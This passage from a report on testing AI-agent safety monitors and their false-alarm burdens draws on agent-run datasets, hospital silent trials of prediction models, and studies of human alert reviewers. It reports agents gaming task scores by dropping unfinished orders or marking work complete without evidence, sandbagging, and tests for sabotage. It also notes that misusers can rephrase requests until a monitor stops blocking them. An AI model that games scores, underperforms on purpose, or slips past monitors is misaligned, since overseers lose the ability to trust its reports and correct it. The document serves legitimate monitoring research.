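### Tests on recorded agent runs

Live traffic rarely comes with reliable labels, so researchers also test monitors on recorded runs that people have reviewed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a collection of 10,919 runs in which AI agents worked on software and research tasks. Some runs show reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring), and others show sandbagging (deliberately performing below ability). At a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs.

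METR reports these results for the 2,690 runs that people had reviewed, 62% of which showed some unwanted behaviour. The table applies a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 5% to other base rates.

| Base rate | Flags per million sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 62%, as in the reviewed runs | 548,000 | 97% |
| 2% | 66,000 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 50,800 | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 50,080 | 0.2% |

METR warns that the frequency of bad runs in MALT is not a meaningful base rate. It found many of the natural examples by searching for suspicious words and unusual scores, and it created 1,505 others by telling models to misbehave or by editing their transcripts. The prompted examples are often obvious, and METR notes that a real agent might be subtler.

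The right base rate depends on what the owners want to catch. Attempts by an agent to sabotage its developer may be extremely rare. Disabling a failing test or merging code without the required review may be much more common, plausibly occurring in a few per cent of coding sessions. The rate also depends on which sessions are counted, because an agent can skip a required review only in sessions that require one. If a few customers with strict review rules account for most of these sessions, they will also account for most of the correct flags for skipped reviews.

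Even at a base rate of 2%, the six reviewers at the invented service from earlier sections would receive 66,000 alerts a day and could read only 432. METR similarly concludes that such monitors can be useful where people have time to check some false positives, but need significant improvement where very few false positives are acceptable.

MALT is too small to show whether a monitor has made that improvement. On the 1,014 runs that reviewers confirmed as harmless, a monitor with a false-positive rate at the service's limit of about 0.034% would raise about 0.34 false flags on average, and a monitor with three times that rate would raise about one.

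METR presumes that the 8,229 unreviewed runs are harmless but estimates that about 6% are mislabeled. If researchers used these runs to measure false positives, a perfect monitor would flag the mislabeled 6% and appear to have a false positive rate of 6%. To measure very low false positive rates, researchers need labels that are more accurate than the monitor.

Results on short examples may also overstate how well a monitor handles agents. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, the four strongest monitors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long agent runs than on the other open-ended examples. The long runs came from MALT and a collection called TRACE. At the same threshold, a Gemini model had the lowest false positive rate, while GPT-5 Nano treated many harmless responses as suspicious. Switching models without adjusting the threshold could therefore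 change the alert volume considerably.

A monitor with a high catch rate can still raise many false alarms, even in a favourable test. OpenTools' news report *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking in agent logs. It reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. If live traffic contained ten times as many harmless runs per bad run, the same monitor would raise 30,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches, and its precision would fall to about 6%.

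When there is nothing to find, every flag is false and precision is zero. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes tests of whether four Claude models would sabotage work without any prompting. A language model flagged some of the runs, but human reviewers found that every flag was wrong, so the tests found no unprompted sabotage. Someone who looked only at the flags would have reported sabotage.

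### Honest failures as a source of false alarms

Agents fail at tasks far more often than they cheat, and the two can look alike. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether monitors can tell them apart. An AI agent had to match four orders with delivery records and submit a report. It could see its score, the share of orders in the report that it had marked as complete. The agent could raise this score by removing unfinished orders from the report or marking orders complete without evidence. An honest agent that recorded the wrong quantities could also get a score higher than its real progress.

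Kezendirane replayed each run to find out what had happened. In the first set of 60 runs, 14 contained an attempt to game the score, 35 were honest failures and nine were honest successes. The remaining two fit none of these groups. The table shows how several monitors performed when they received the full log and a list of changes to the agent's records. One set of instructions defined cheating as the two known tricks, and the other as anything that raises the score without real progress.

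| Monitor | Definition of cheating | Attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small model | Known tricks | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model | Known tricks | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on the score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | Known tricks | 14 | 1 |

Changing the small model's instructions had much the same effect as moving a threshold. Depending on the instructions, the model either caught almost every attempt but flagged more than half of the honest failures, or flagged no honest failures but missed most of the attempts. The more capable model was better at distinguishing attempts from honest failures, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because there were only 14 attempts.

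More information didn't always help either. When Kezendirane added the list of record changes to the full log, the small model with the first set of instructions caught 13 attempts instead of 10, but it also flagged 20 honest failures instead of 10.

The fixed rules did best because they encoded the two known tricks exactly. To test the monitors on an unfamiliar trick, Kezendirane wrote runs in which the agent added extra orders to its report and completed those to raise its score. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, even though it usually described the agent's actions correctly. The small model, given only the full log, flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar honest runs. However, its explanations described events that had not happened, such as the agent removing orders, so a reviewer who checked the explanation against the log might dismiss a correct alert.

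This was a simulated task with small agents, so the percentages won't carry over to a real service, but the mechanism probably will. Suppose 20% of the invented service's 1,000,000 daily sessions end in an honest failure. A monitor that flagged 20 out of 35 of those failures would raise about 114,000 false alarms a day. One that flagged 1 in 35 would still raise about 5,700, thirteen times what the reviewers can read. If an update to the agent then halved its failure rate, the false alarms would also halve, with no change to the monitor.

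## Silent trials of prediction models in hospitals

Hospitals that run silent trials can later check patients' records to see who became ill, an advantage that the owners of AI monitors mostly lack. The records cover both flagged and unflagged patients, so a hospital can calculate recall directly and largely avoid verification bias.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched for trials published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75 of the 891 articles it found. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical measures such as precision and recall. Far fewer described checking the model's outputs against clinical findings made on site, and they included relatively little about how staff would work with the tool. Adelaide University, which led the review, says in *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that no formal guidelines for silent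 trials exist.

Many medical AI products may reach the market without a silent trial. According to HealthDay (2026), only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration were linked to registered prospective trials. Hospitals can run a silent trial without registering it, so the share of devices tested prospectively is probably higher.

### A model that flagged every kidney

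Some infants have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. It often clears up without treatment, but some children need surgery. *The silent trial* describes a model from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that predicts from an ultrasound scan which kidneys will need an operation. Doctors follow these children with repeated scans and sometimes with tests that involve radiation and catheters, so a reliable early prediction could spare some children a lot of discomfort.

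The developers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and held back a random fifth for testing. They set the model's threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys because they considered a missed obstruction the worst error. From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on new scans while the clinical team treated the children as usual.

The table includes the AUROC, a common summary of how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

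| Test | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back scans | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| First silent trial, with age and side of the body added | 0.51 | 100% | 100% |
| First silent trial, with the image format also corrected | 0.85 | 98% | 68% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 46% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged all 523 scans. Its AUROC was 0.50, with a zero-width confidence interval, which suggests that the model gave nearly every scan the same score and that changing the threshold could not have fixed the problem.

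The main cause of the lower AUROC was the file format. The original scans were JPEGs, which compress images and slightly alter them, while the new ones were PNGs, which keep every pixel intact. When the team saved the new scans as JPEGs before passing them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The team also considered age and kidney side, because the children in the trial were younger than those in the original data (35 weeks on average, compared with 61) and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model barely helped.

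The team then retrained the model on both sets of scans and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans. This trial is better evidence of a recovery than the first trial's corrected result, because the team had used the first trial's data to find the fault.

The repaired model would still create a lot of work. The published rates imply that it flagged about half of the scans in the second trial and only a fifth of those flags were correct. Precision was higher in the first trial, at 26%, even though the model was completely broken, because 26% of those scans showed obstructed kidneys, compared with 11% in the second. Recall in the second trial was well above the 90% target, so the hospital could probably raise the threshold to remove some false alarms.

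The labels are also imperfect, because a kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, and that decision depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. The 523 scans in the first trial came from only 150 children, so they provide less independent evidence than scans from 523 different children would.

A flag rate of 100% is obvious within days, long before anyone knows which children will need surgery. If the wrong file format had made the model flag nothing, the team might have assumed until the first operations that it was seeing a run of healthy patients.

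Besides measuring accuracy, the team used the silent period to check how easy the model was to use and what families thought of AI. Getting a prediction took less than a minute, even for someone without training. Of 44 families who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, so the team learned what it would need to explain before a launch.

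### The first Epic sepsis model

McCradden and colleagues see a lack of local evidence as a major gap in the growing agreement on how to introduce medical AI. A hospital may know how well a product worked for its developer but not how well it works for the hospital's own patients. Their consortium, CANAIRI, aims to write guidance on silent trials, and McCradden would like the trials to become mandatory.

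The best-known example of this problem is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, a US maker of patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

In 2021, researchers published a backtest of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model flagged 18% of all patients but only 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

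The gap arose partly because Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis at the time clinicians recognised it. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, which doctors often order once they suspect an infection. A model can therefore appear accurate by picking up signs of what the doctor already suspects. To address this, the Michigan researchers removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

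They also counted the patients for whom an alert could have made a difference. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. It flagged 6,971 patients in total, or about 38 for every patient whose treatment an alert might have improved. By the usual measure of precision, there were about eight flags for each correct one. The owners of an AI monitor could likewise check how many of its correct flags concern events that nobody had already noticed.

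### How alert volume changed in 2020

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the first Epic model's alerts before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. It counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table shows the daily totals for all 24 hospitals.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
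|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks before | 10,302 | 881 | 9% |
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, the number of alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Part of the rise in the share occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, leaving fewer of the healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%, and the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day. The rest of the rise came from new alerts, presumably from patients who were sicker than before.

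A silent trial in the preceding months would not have predicted this. Daily alerts stayed between 863 and 983 from eight weeks before the first case to the week it arrived. The hospitals could have forecast about 920 alerts a day with considerable confidence, but five weeks later they would have had over 60% more.

The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. The study didn't measure how many of the extra alerts were correct. Many may have been correct, since COVID-19 patients often deteriorated, but Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when resources are short. Hospitals had also designed their response to sepsis mainly for bacterial infections, so a correct alert could still trigger the wrong procedure.

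A similar change could affect an AI monitor if a company lost most of its casual users but kept those who run long, complicated tasks. Traffic would fall, but the number of flags might rise. The monitor's owners should keep counting flags after launch, and they need a quick way to pause or restrict the alerts.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of the model, which each hospital trains on its own patients' records. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

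*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of the new version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in and around Boston. From 17 March to 31 August 2024, the model scored 198,494 visits, including those of patients who went home from the emergency department. At a threshold that balanced recall against false positives, it flagged 21% of visits, with 82% recall and 11% precision.

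Those figures work out to about 250 flagged visits a day across the whole system, or 28 per hospital. About 29 of the 250 were correct. This assumes one alert per visit. Since the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, alerting on every high score would produce many more alerts. Half of the correct flags came at least 3.4 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

Even at the best-balanced threshold for patients admitted through the emergency department, which was twice as high, the model flagged 36% of them, with a precision of 20%. Precision didn't exceed 50% at any threshold. The model's accuracy didn't drift noticeably during the five and a half months.

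The trial also showed how much the results depend on which definition of sepsis is used as the label. Doctors and agencies use several, and Dutta and colleagues tested three.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

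The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its precision was much lower than under Sepsis-3, which counts more than twice as many patients as septic. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a high value is a poor guide to how many false alarms staff will get. A team labeling an AI monitor's flags has the same problem whenever its definition of harm is open to interpretation.

### Different workloads from the same model

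*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the new version of the model with the original at four health systems. The study took place just after the new version launched, while the original kept running silently for comparison. The new version had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

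The researchers set the threshold at each site to give 60% recall. The daily numbers in the table are approximate and were calculated by dividing the published totals by the length of each study period.

| Health system | Visits per day | Threshold | Flagged visits per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 270 | 14 | 51 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 68 | 29 | 10 | 26% |
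| Emory Healthcare (six hospitals) | 890 | 37 | 72 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 270 | 35 | 14 | 20% |

Michigan and MetroHealth have about the same number of visits a day, but at the same recall Michigan would get more than three times as many flags. Michigan's patients tend to have more complex illnesses, and more of its sepsis cases begin after the patient has left the emergency department, when sepsis is probably harder to predict. A hospital that copies another's threshold could therefore get far more alerts than it expected, or much lower recall.

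The 60% figure excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis in the first hour of a visit, before having a blood count, because the model isn't reliable under those conditions. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as misses, recall there drops to about 42%.

The number of alerts per correct alert also depends on how they are counted. If each high score is a separate alert that has to predict sepsis within the next four hours, staff would see 24 to 69 alerts for every correct one. That falls to four to eight if a correct score only has to come before sepsis at some point in the stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies judge a model by patient-level results, such as each patient's highest score, which hides repeated alerts. Suppressing further alerts for eight hours after the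 first would greatly reduce the total, according to Wong and colleagues, but precision would stay low.

Since the new version was live, its alerts may have influenced the labels. A doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so some alerts could have counted as correct partly because of the orders they prompted. The researchers think this effect was small because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels. A silent trial like the one in Boston doesn't have this problem.

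Epic has cited the four-site study in its defence. The trade journalist Vaidya reports that Epic, responding to an analysis that pooled studies of its models, said most of those studies concerned first-generation versions and researchers had since independently validated the current sepsis model. That is a fair point about accuracy, but the four-site study also found low precision and a high alert burden.

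Better accuracy doesn't establish that patients benefit. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, distinguish monitoring a model's performance, including its alert burden, from estimating its effect on patients. A silent trial can only monitor performance, because nobody acts on the alerts.

### Thresholds chosen by workload

Kaiser Permanente, a large US health care provider, considered workload from the start when developing its Advance Alert Monitor. This model predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will need intensive care or die within the next 12 hours. Its developers compared it with two other scores, with thresholds for all three set to produce one alert a day in a unit of 35 patients. At that workload, the model had a recall of 49%, while the other two had 44% and 40%.

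Before the launch, clinicians agreed on a threshold for live use that corresponds to a predicted risk of 8%. About one alert in ten to twelve is correct at this threshold, which they considered an acceptable workload, and they accepted low recall in return. One account reports recall of about 25%, lower than in the comparison, perhaps because of a different threshold or way of counting cases.

Each alert goes first to a remote team of specially trained nurses, who review the patient's chart, according to AHRQ, a US government health agency. If necessary, they contact a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who follows up with the staff at the bedside. The programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year at 21 hospitals, or about two per hospital per day. Mass General Brigham's silent trial produced 28 flagged visits per hospital per day, though that figure includes emergency patients who went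 home, and the two models detect different conditions.

Other hospitals use remote staff in the same way. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* describes technicians who check alerts from wearable sensors and dismiss about half of them before a nurse sees them. This reduces the nurses' workload, but technicians, like nurses, can dismiss a correct alert by mistake. A hospital with such a system should follow up a sample of patients whose alerts were dismissed to see how often that happens.

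Kaiser Permanente introduced the system at different hospitals at different times, which also let researchers study its effect on patients. Kaiser reports that they compared 15,487 patients who reached the alert threshold with 28,462 who would have triggered an alert if the system had been active, and that mortality was 16% lower in the first group. Flagged patients are much sicker than the average patient, so the comparison depends on the second group, which amounts to a set of shadow flags. Kaiser didn't assign individual patients at random, so other improvements in care may explain part of the difference. The result also applies to the model together with its nurses and procedures, so another hospital couldn't expect the same benefit from the model alone.

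### Whether to act on a silent flag

A silent model that works will sometimes identify a patient in danger while the staff remain unaware. In the Boston trial, this could have happened up to 29 times a day. Many of those patients were probably already being treated or were treated soon afterwards, but a delay may have harmed some of them.

*The silent trial* argues that running a model silently protects patients from unvalidated predictions. Its first trial strongly supports this view. If doctors had felt obliged to act on every flag, they might have sent infants with healthy kidneys for invasive tests in response to flags caused by a file format. Patients in a silent trial also receive the same care they would without the model. Mass General Brigham's ethics board waived the consent requirement for its sepsis trial because the study posed minimal risk.

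This argument weakens as results come in. After three months of mostly correct predictions, the hospital can no longer claim that the scores are meaningless. The argument also depends on what response a prediction would call for. Asking a nurse to look at a patient's chart takes a few minutes and is unlikely to do harm, so even a model with low precision could justify it. Surgery or a strong drug would require much better evidence.

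Acting on flags also damages the trial. If a doctor sees a flag and prevents the illness, the records will show a false positive. If the hospital compromises by acting only on the highest scores, it should report those patients separately.

A hospital could instead store the scores where nobody can read them until the trial ends, so that no researcher has to watch a flagged patient get worse. This prevents the scores from influencing care during the trial, but it doesn't help the patient, and the hospital has deliberately avoided knowing something that might have helped. A better arrangement would be to have an independent clinician review the results at fixed dates, with the authority to end the silent trial early. Drug trials often have a committee with a similar role.

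The four health systems that replaced the first Epic model relied on its alerts for patient care. Testing both versions silently would have meant switching those alerts off, which the researchers considered unfeasible. A hospital that already has a live model can run the new version silently alongside it, but has to account for the old alerts' effect on who gets treated and tested.

### What carries over to AI monitors

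The fault in the kidney model could easily occur in an AI monitor. A software update might change how an agent's actions appear in the log, or cut off long messages before the monitor reads them. The monitor's owners can check for this by running the same events through the test and live systems and comparing the scores. Hospitals of similar size also had different workloads, which strengthens the case for setting separate thresholds for different customers.

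Most AI monitors target events so rare that false positive rates like the hospitals' would produce too many false alerts. In the Boston trial, 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, and the model wrongly flagged 19.3% of the rest. If a monitor with the same recall and false positive rate checked a million sessions a day, of which 100 were harmful, it would raise about 193,000 flags a day, and about one in 2,300 would be correct.

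Outcomes are also easier to observe in hospitals than in AI agents' sessions. *AI as an intervention* recommends that silent trials measure an outcome that occurs soon and is closely related to the one that matters most. For sepsis, laboratory results and prescriptions serve this purpose, and hospitals already collect them for every patient. The resulting labels have gaps, because the Sepsis-3 definition misses patients whose infection nobody investigated or treated. If the model correctly flags such a patient, the flag counts as a false positive. An AI agent's log usually contains nothing equivalent to a laboratory result, and a million sessions are too many to check by hand.

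Someone who wants to misuse an AI system may rephrase a request until the monitor stops blocking it, whereas patients don't change their symptoms to avoid a sepsis alert. The monitor's recall against deliberate misuse may therefore fall after launch, even if the monitor and the rest of the traffic stay the same. Its owners can get some idea of the likely drop by having testers attack a copy that blocks requests and lets them try again.

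## Experiments on people who review flagged events

Reviewers who complain of too many alerts may mean that they can't read them all, that too few are real, or that they have been reading for too long. More staff would help with the first problem, a better monitor with the second, and shorter shifts with the third.

Live data rarely show which of these matters most, because they change together. When the invented service raises its threshold from 0.70 to 0.80, daily alerts fall from 590 to 320 and precision rises from 15% to 25%. An experiment can change one thing at a time. In *Cyber Vigilance* (2014), Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues had people watch for computer attacks in a 40-minute simulation. Participants detected fewer attacks as the session went on, when attacks made up a smaller share of events, and when events arrived faster.

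Most experiments vary only one of the three factors. Psychologists have studied the share of real targets in most detail, but few experiments directly test the effect of the number of alerts.

### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, where prevalence means the base rate.

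Reviewers see only flagged events, so the prevalence of harmful events among those they review is the monitor's precision. At the invented service, one session in 10,000 is harmful, but one alert in four is correct at the 0.80 threshold. Its reviewers are therefore much closer to the experiment's easier conditions than to its hardest one. They would be in the hardest condition if the monitor had a precision of 0.9%, like the weaker one in the earlier example.

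Signal detection theory offers an explanation. It separates a person's sensitivity (d′), which is how well they can tell targets from harmless items, from their criterion (c), which is how much evidence they need before they report a target:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28.

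Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* shows the difference clearly. Ten people looked for tools among photographs of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. The last two columns of the table give the formulas' results for the group's averages.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
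| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

When tools were rare, people were just as good at telling them from other objects, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one, so they missed more tools and raised fewer false alarms.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets shifted the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1) and had no clear effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Most of the experiments used a prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few tested values just above 10%, where many monitors' precision might lie.

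Demanding more evidence for rare events can be reasonable. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible and treats both kinds as equally bad, the theory's best criterion would miss 11% of the real cases if half of the alerts were real, 21% if a quarter were, and 29% if 15% were. The last two figures happen to be close to the 20% and 30% miss rates assumed for the invented service at its two thresholds.

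Missing a harmful session is usually far worse than reading a harmless one twice. The owners could tell reviewers this, but a warning may not be enough. Fleck and Mitroff told participants that tools would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" out of habit, but the participants still missed 31% of the rarest tools.

### Where the effect weakens

Fleck and Mitroff gave another ten people a key that reversed their previous answer. Corrections cut the share of tools this group missed from 8% to 4% when half of the pictures contained one, and from 27% to 10% when only 2% did. People had often noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. The average response took less than three seconds, and people answered faster than usual shortly before a miss.

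Later experiments found that a correction key reduced the effect without eliminating it. Reviewers who spend five minutes on an alert should make few slips of this kind, but those clicking through approval prompts work at a pace closer to that of the laboratory participants. An option to undo the last answer is easy to provide, as long as the system waits a few seconds before acting on an approval.

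Some researchers found no prevalence effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a large radiology study with no significant effect, and note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

Training doesn't seem to prevent people from missing rare targets. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained staff missed them too, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Attention may matter more. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched, and concluded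 that mind wandering accounts for most missed rare targets.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Reviewers of AI alerts seldom learn whether they dismissed one correctly, so these laboratory figures may overstate how many true alerts they would miss.

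Without feedback, people can also flag too many cases. In some sorting tasks, as members of a category became rarer, people began to count borderline cases as members, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. In search tasks, withholding feedback has mostly removed the usual bias toward missing rare targets without reversing it.

If an update to an AI agent halved the number of harmful sessions and concept change led reviewers to confirm milder cases, the monitor's precision would appear steady even though it had fallen. The monitor's owners could detect this by mixing the same set of old alerts into the queue every month and checking whether reviewers still label them the same way.

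### Rare kinds of harm

Some kinds of harm can be extremely rare even in a queue with high precision. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The data come from ordinary play rather than a controlled experiment, so the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

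If nearly all of a monitor's correct alerts concern leaked passwords, its reviewers may become good at confirming leaked passwords and still dismiss the one alert a month about sabotage. An overall hit rate of 80% would not show this problem. The monitor's owners could report the hit rate separately for each kind of harm, using planted alerts for the kinds that live data rarely contains.

Office workers have the same problem with malicious emails. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found in *Hacking The Human* that attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages than when they were more common. Accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer. They describe a "prevalence paradox", in which a filter that removes most attacks leaves people worse at catching the ones that get through.

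An AI monitor can raise or lower the prevalence of harmful events among the cases its reviewers see. If it sends them everything it flags, that prevalence is much higher than in ordinary traffic. If it blocks the obvious cases and sends only the doubtful ones, the prevalence falls. Suppose the invented service automatically blocked the 60 highest-scoring of its 320 daily flags, and 50 of those 60 were correct. The reviewers would then get 260 alerts, of which 30 (12%) were correct. They would have less work, but the harmful events left for them to find would be rarer and harder to recognize.

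### Crying wolf

People in the search experiments have to look at every picture, but someone at work can also ignore an alert, especially if other tasks are waiting. The tendency to respond less often or more slowly after many false alarms is called the cry-wolf effect, and it was part of Axelsson's case against noisy intrusion detectors.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, had people respond to alarms while they worked on another task. Most people roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, but a minority responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

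If reviewers at the invented service behaved this way, they would open only a quarter of its 320 alerts. If they chose those alerts at random and recognised 80% of the real cases they opened, they would catch 16 harmful sessions a day instead of 64, even though they had time to read everything. They would probably choose better than at random. Full-time reviewers also have less reason to skip alerts than people with other work, so the effect is most concerning for companies that send alerts to engineers who have other work to do.

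False alarms may weaken people's trust in a monitor when it is silent, as well as their response to its alarms. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave people a tracking task and an automated aid that warned of faults in a second system. They distinguished compliance, which is acting when the aid raises an alarm, from reliance, which is assuming nothing is wrong when it doesn't. Missed faults mainly reduced reliance, while false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more than misses did.

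Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) found little harm from false alarms in a study of real air traffic control warnings, *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*. Nearly half of the warnings that two aircraft were getting too close were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts did not appear to ignore real ones or respond to them more slowly. Controllers watch the aircraft themselves and had often acted before the warning came. An alert reviewer who sees only what the monitor sends has no such independent view. The warnings' precision, around 50%, was also much higher than in most of the earlier examples.

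### Time on task

The classic experiment on long periods of watching is Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). People watched a clock-like hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

This result applies only partly to alert review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that disappear, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An alert also stays in the queue, so a reviewer whose attention drifts for ten seconds can read it again. Watching an AI agent's actions scroll past in real time is closer to Mackworth's task.

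### Anthropic's test of approval prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published details of the test mentioned earlier, which studied people who approve Claude Code's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers and had them work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

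The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how the decisions overlapped, which is enough to calculate how many commands both stopped, only one stopped, and neither stopped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the classifier and a person to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The people would have added very little, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

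Anthropic published the test to support making auto mode the default in its own product, but didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this study. This matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything, but without the false positive rates, readers can't tell how much of the gap between it and the testers comes from better judgement and how much from a stricter criterion.

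The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own code. A developer whose database is at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. They had also seen at least 50 harmless prompts in a row before the dangerous one, so the drop could come from tiredness, habit or learning that danger was rare.

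Tiredness can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. If they had kept up their early performance, they would have caught about 17% overall instead of 13.6%. The reviewer in Turan's simulation, by contrast, starts out flawless.

The test is a poor guide to how well people review a monitor's alerts. Testers got prompts for routine actions as well as dangerous ones, so a prompt gave them little reason to be suspicious. Someone reviewing an alert, by contrast, knows that a monitor has found something unusual, and may have minutes to look into it without holding up their own work. The 13.6% figure is better evidence about designs in which users must approve one action after another.

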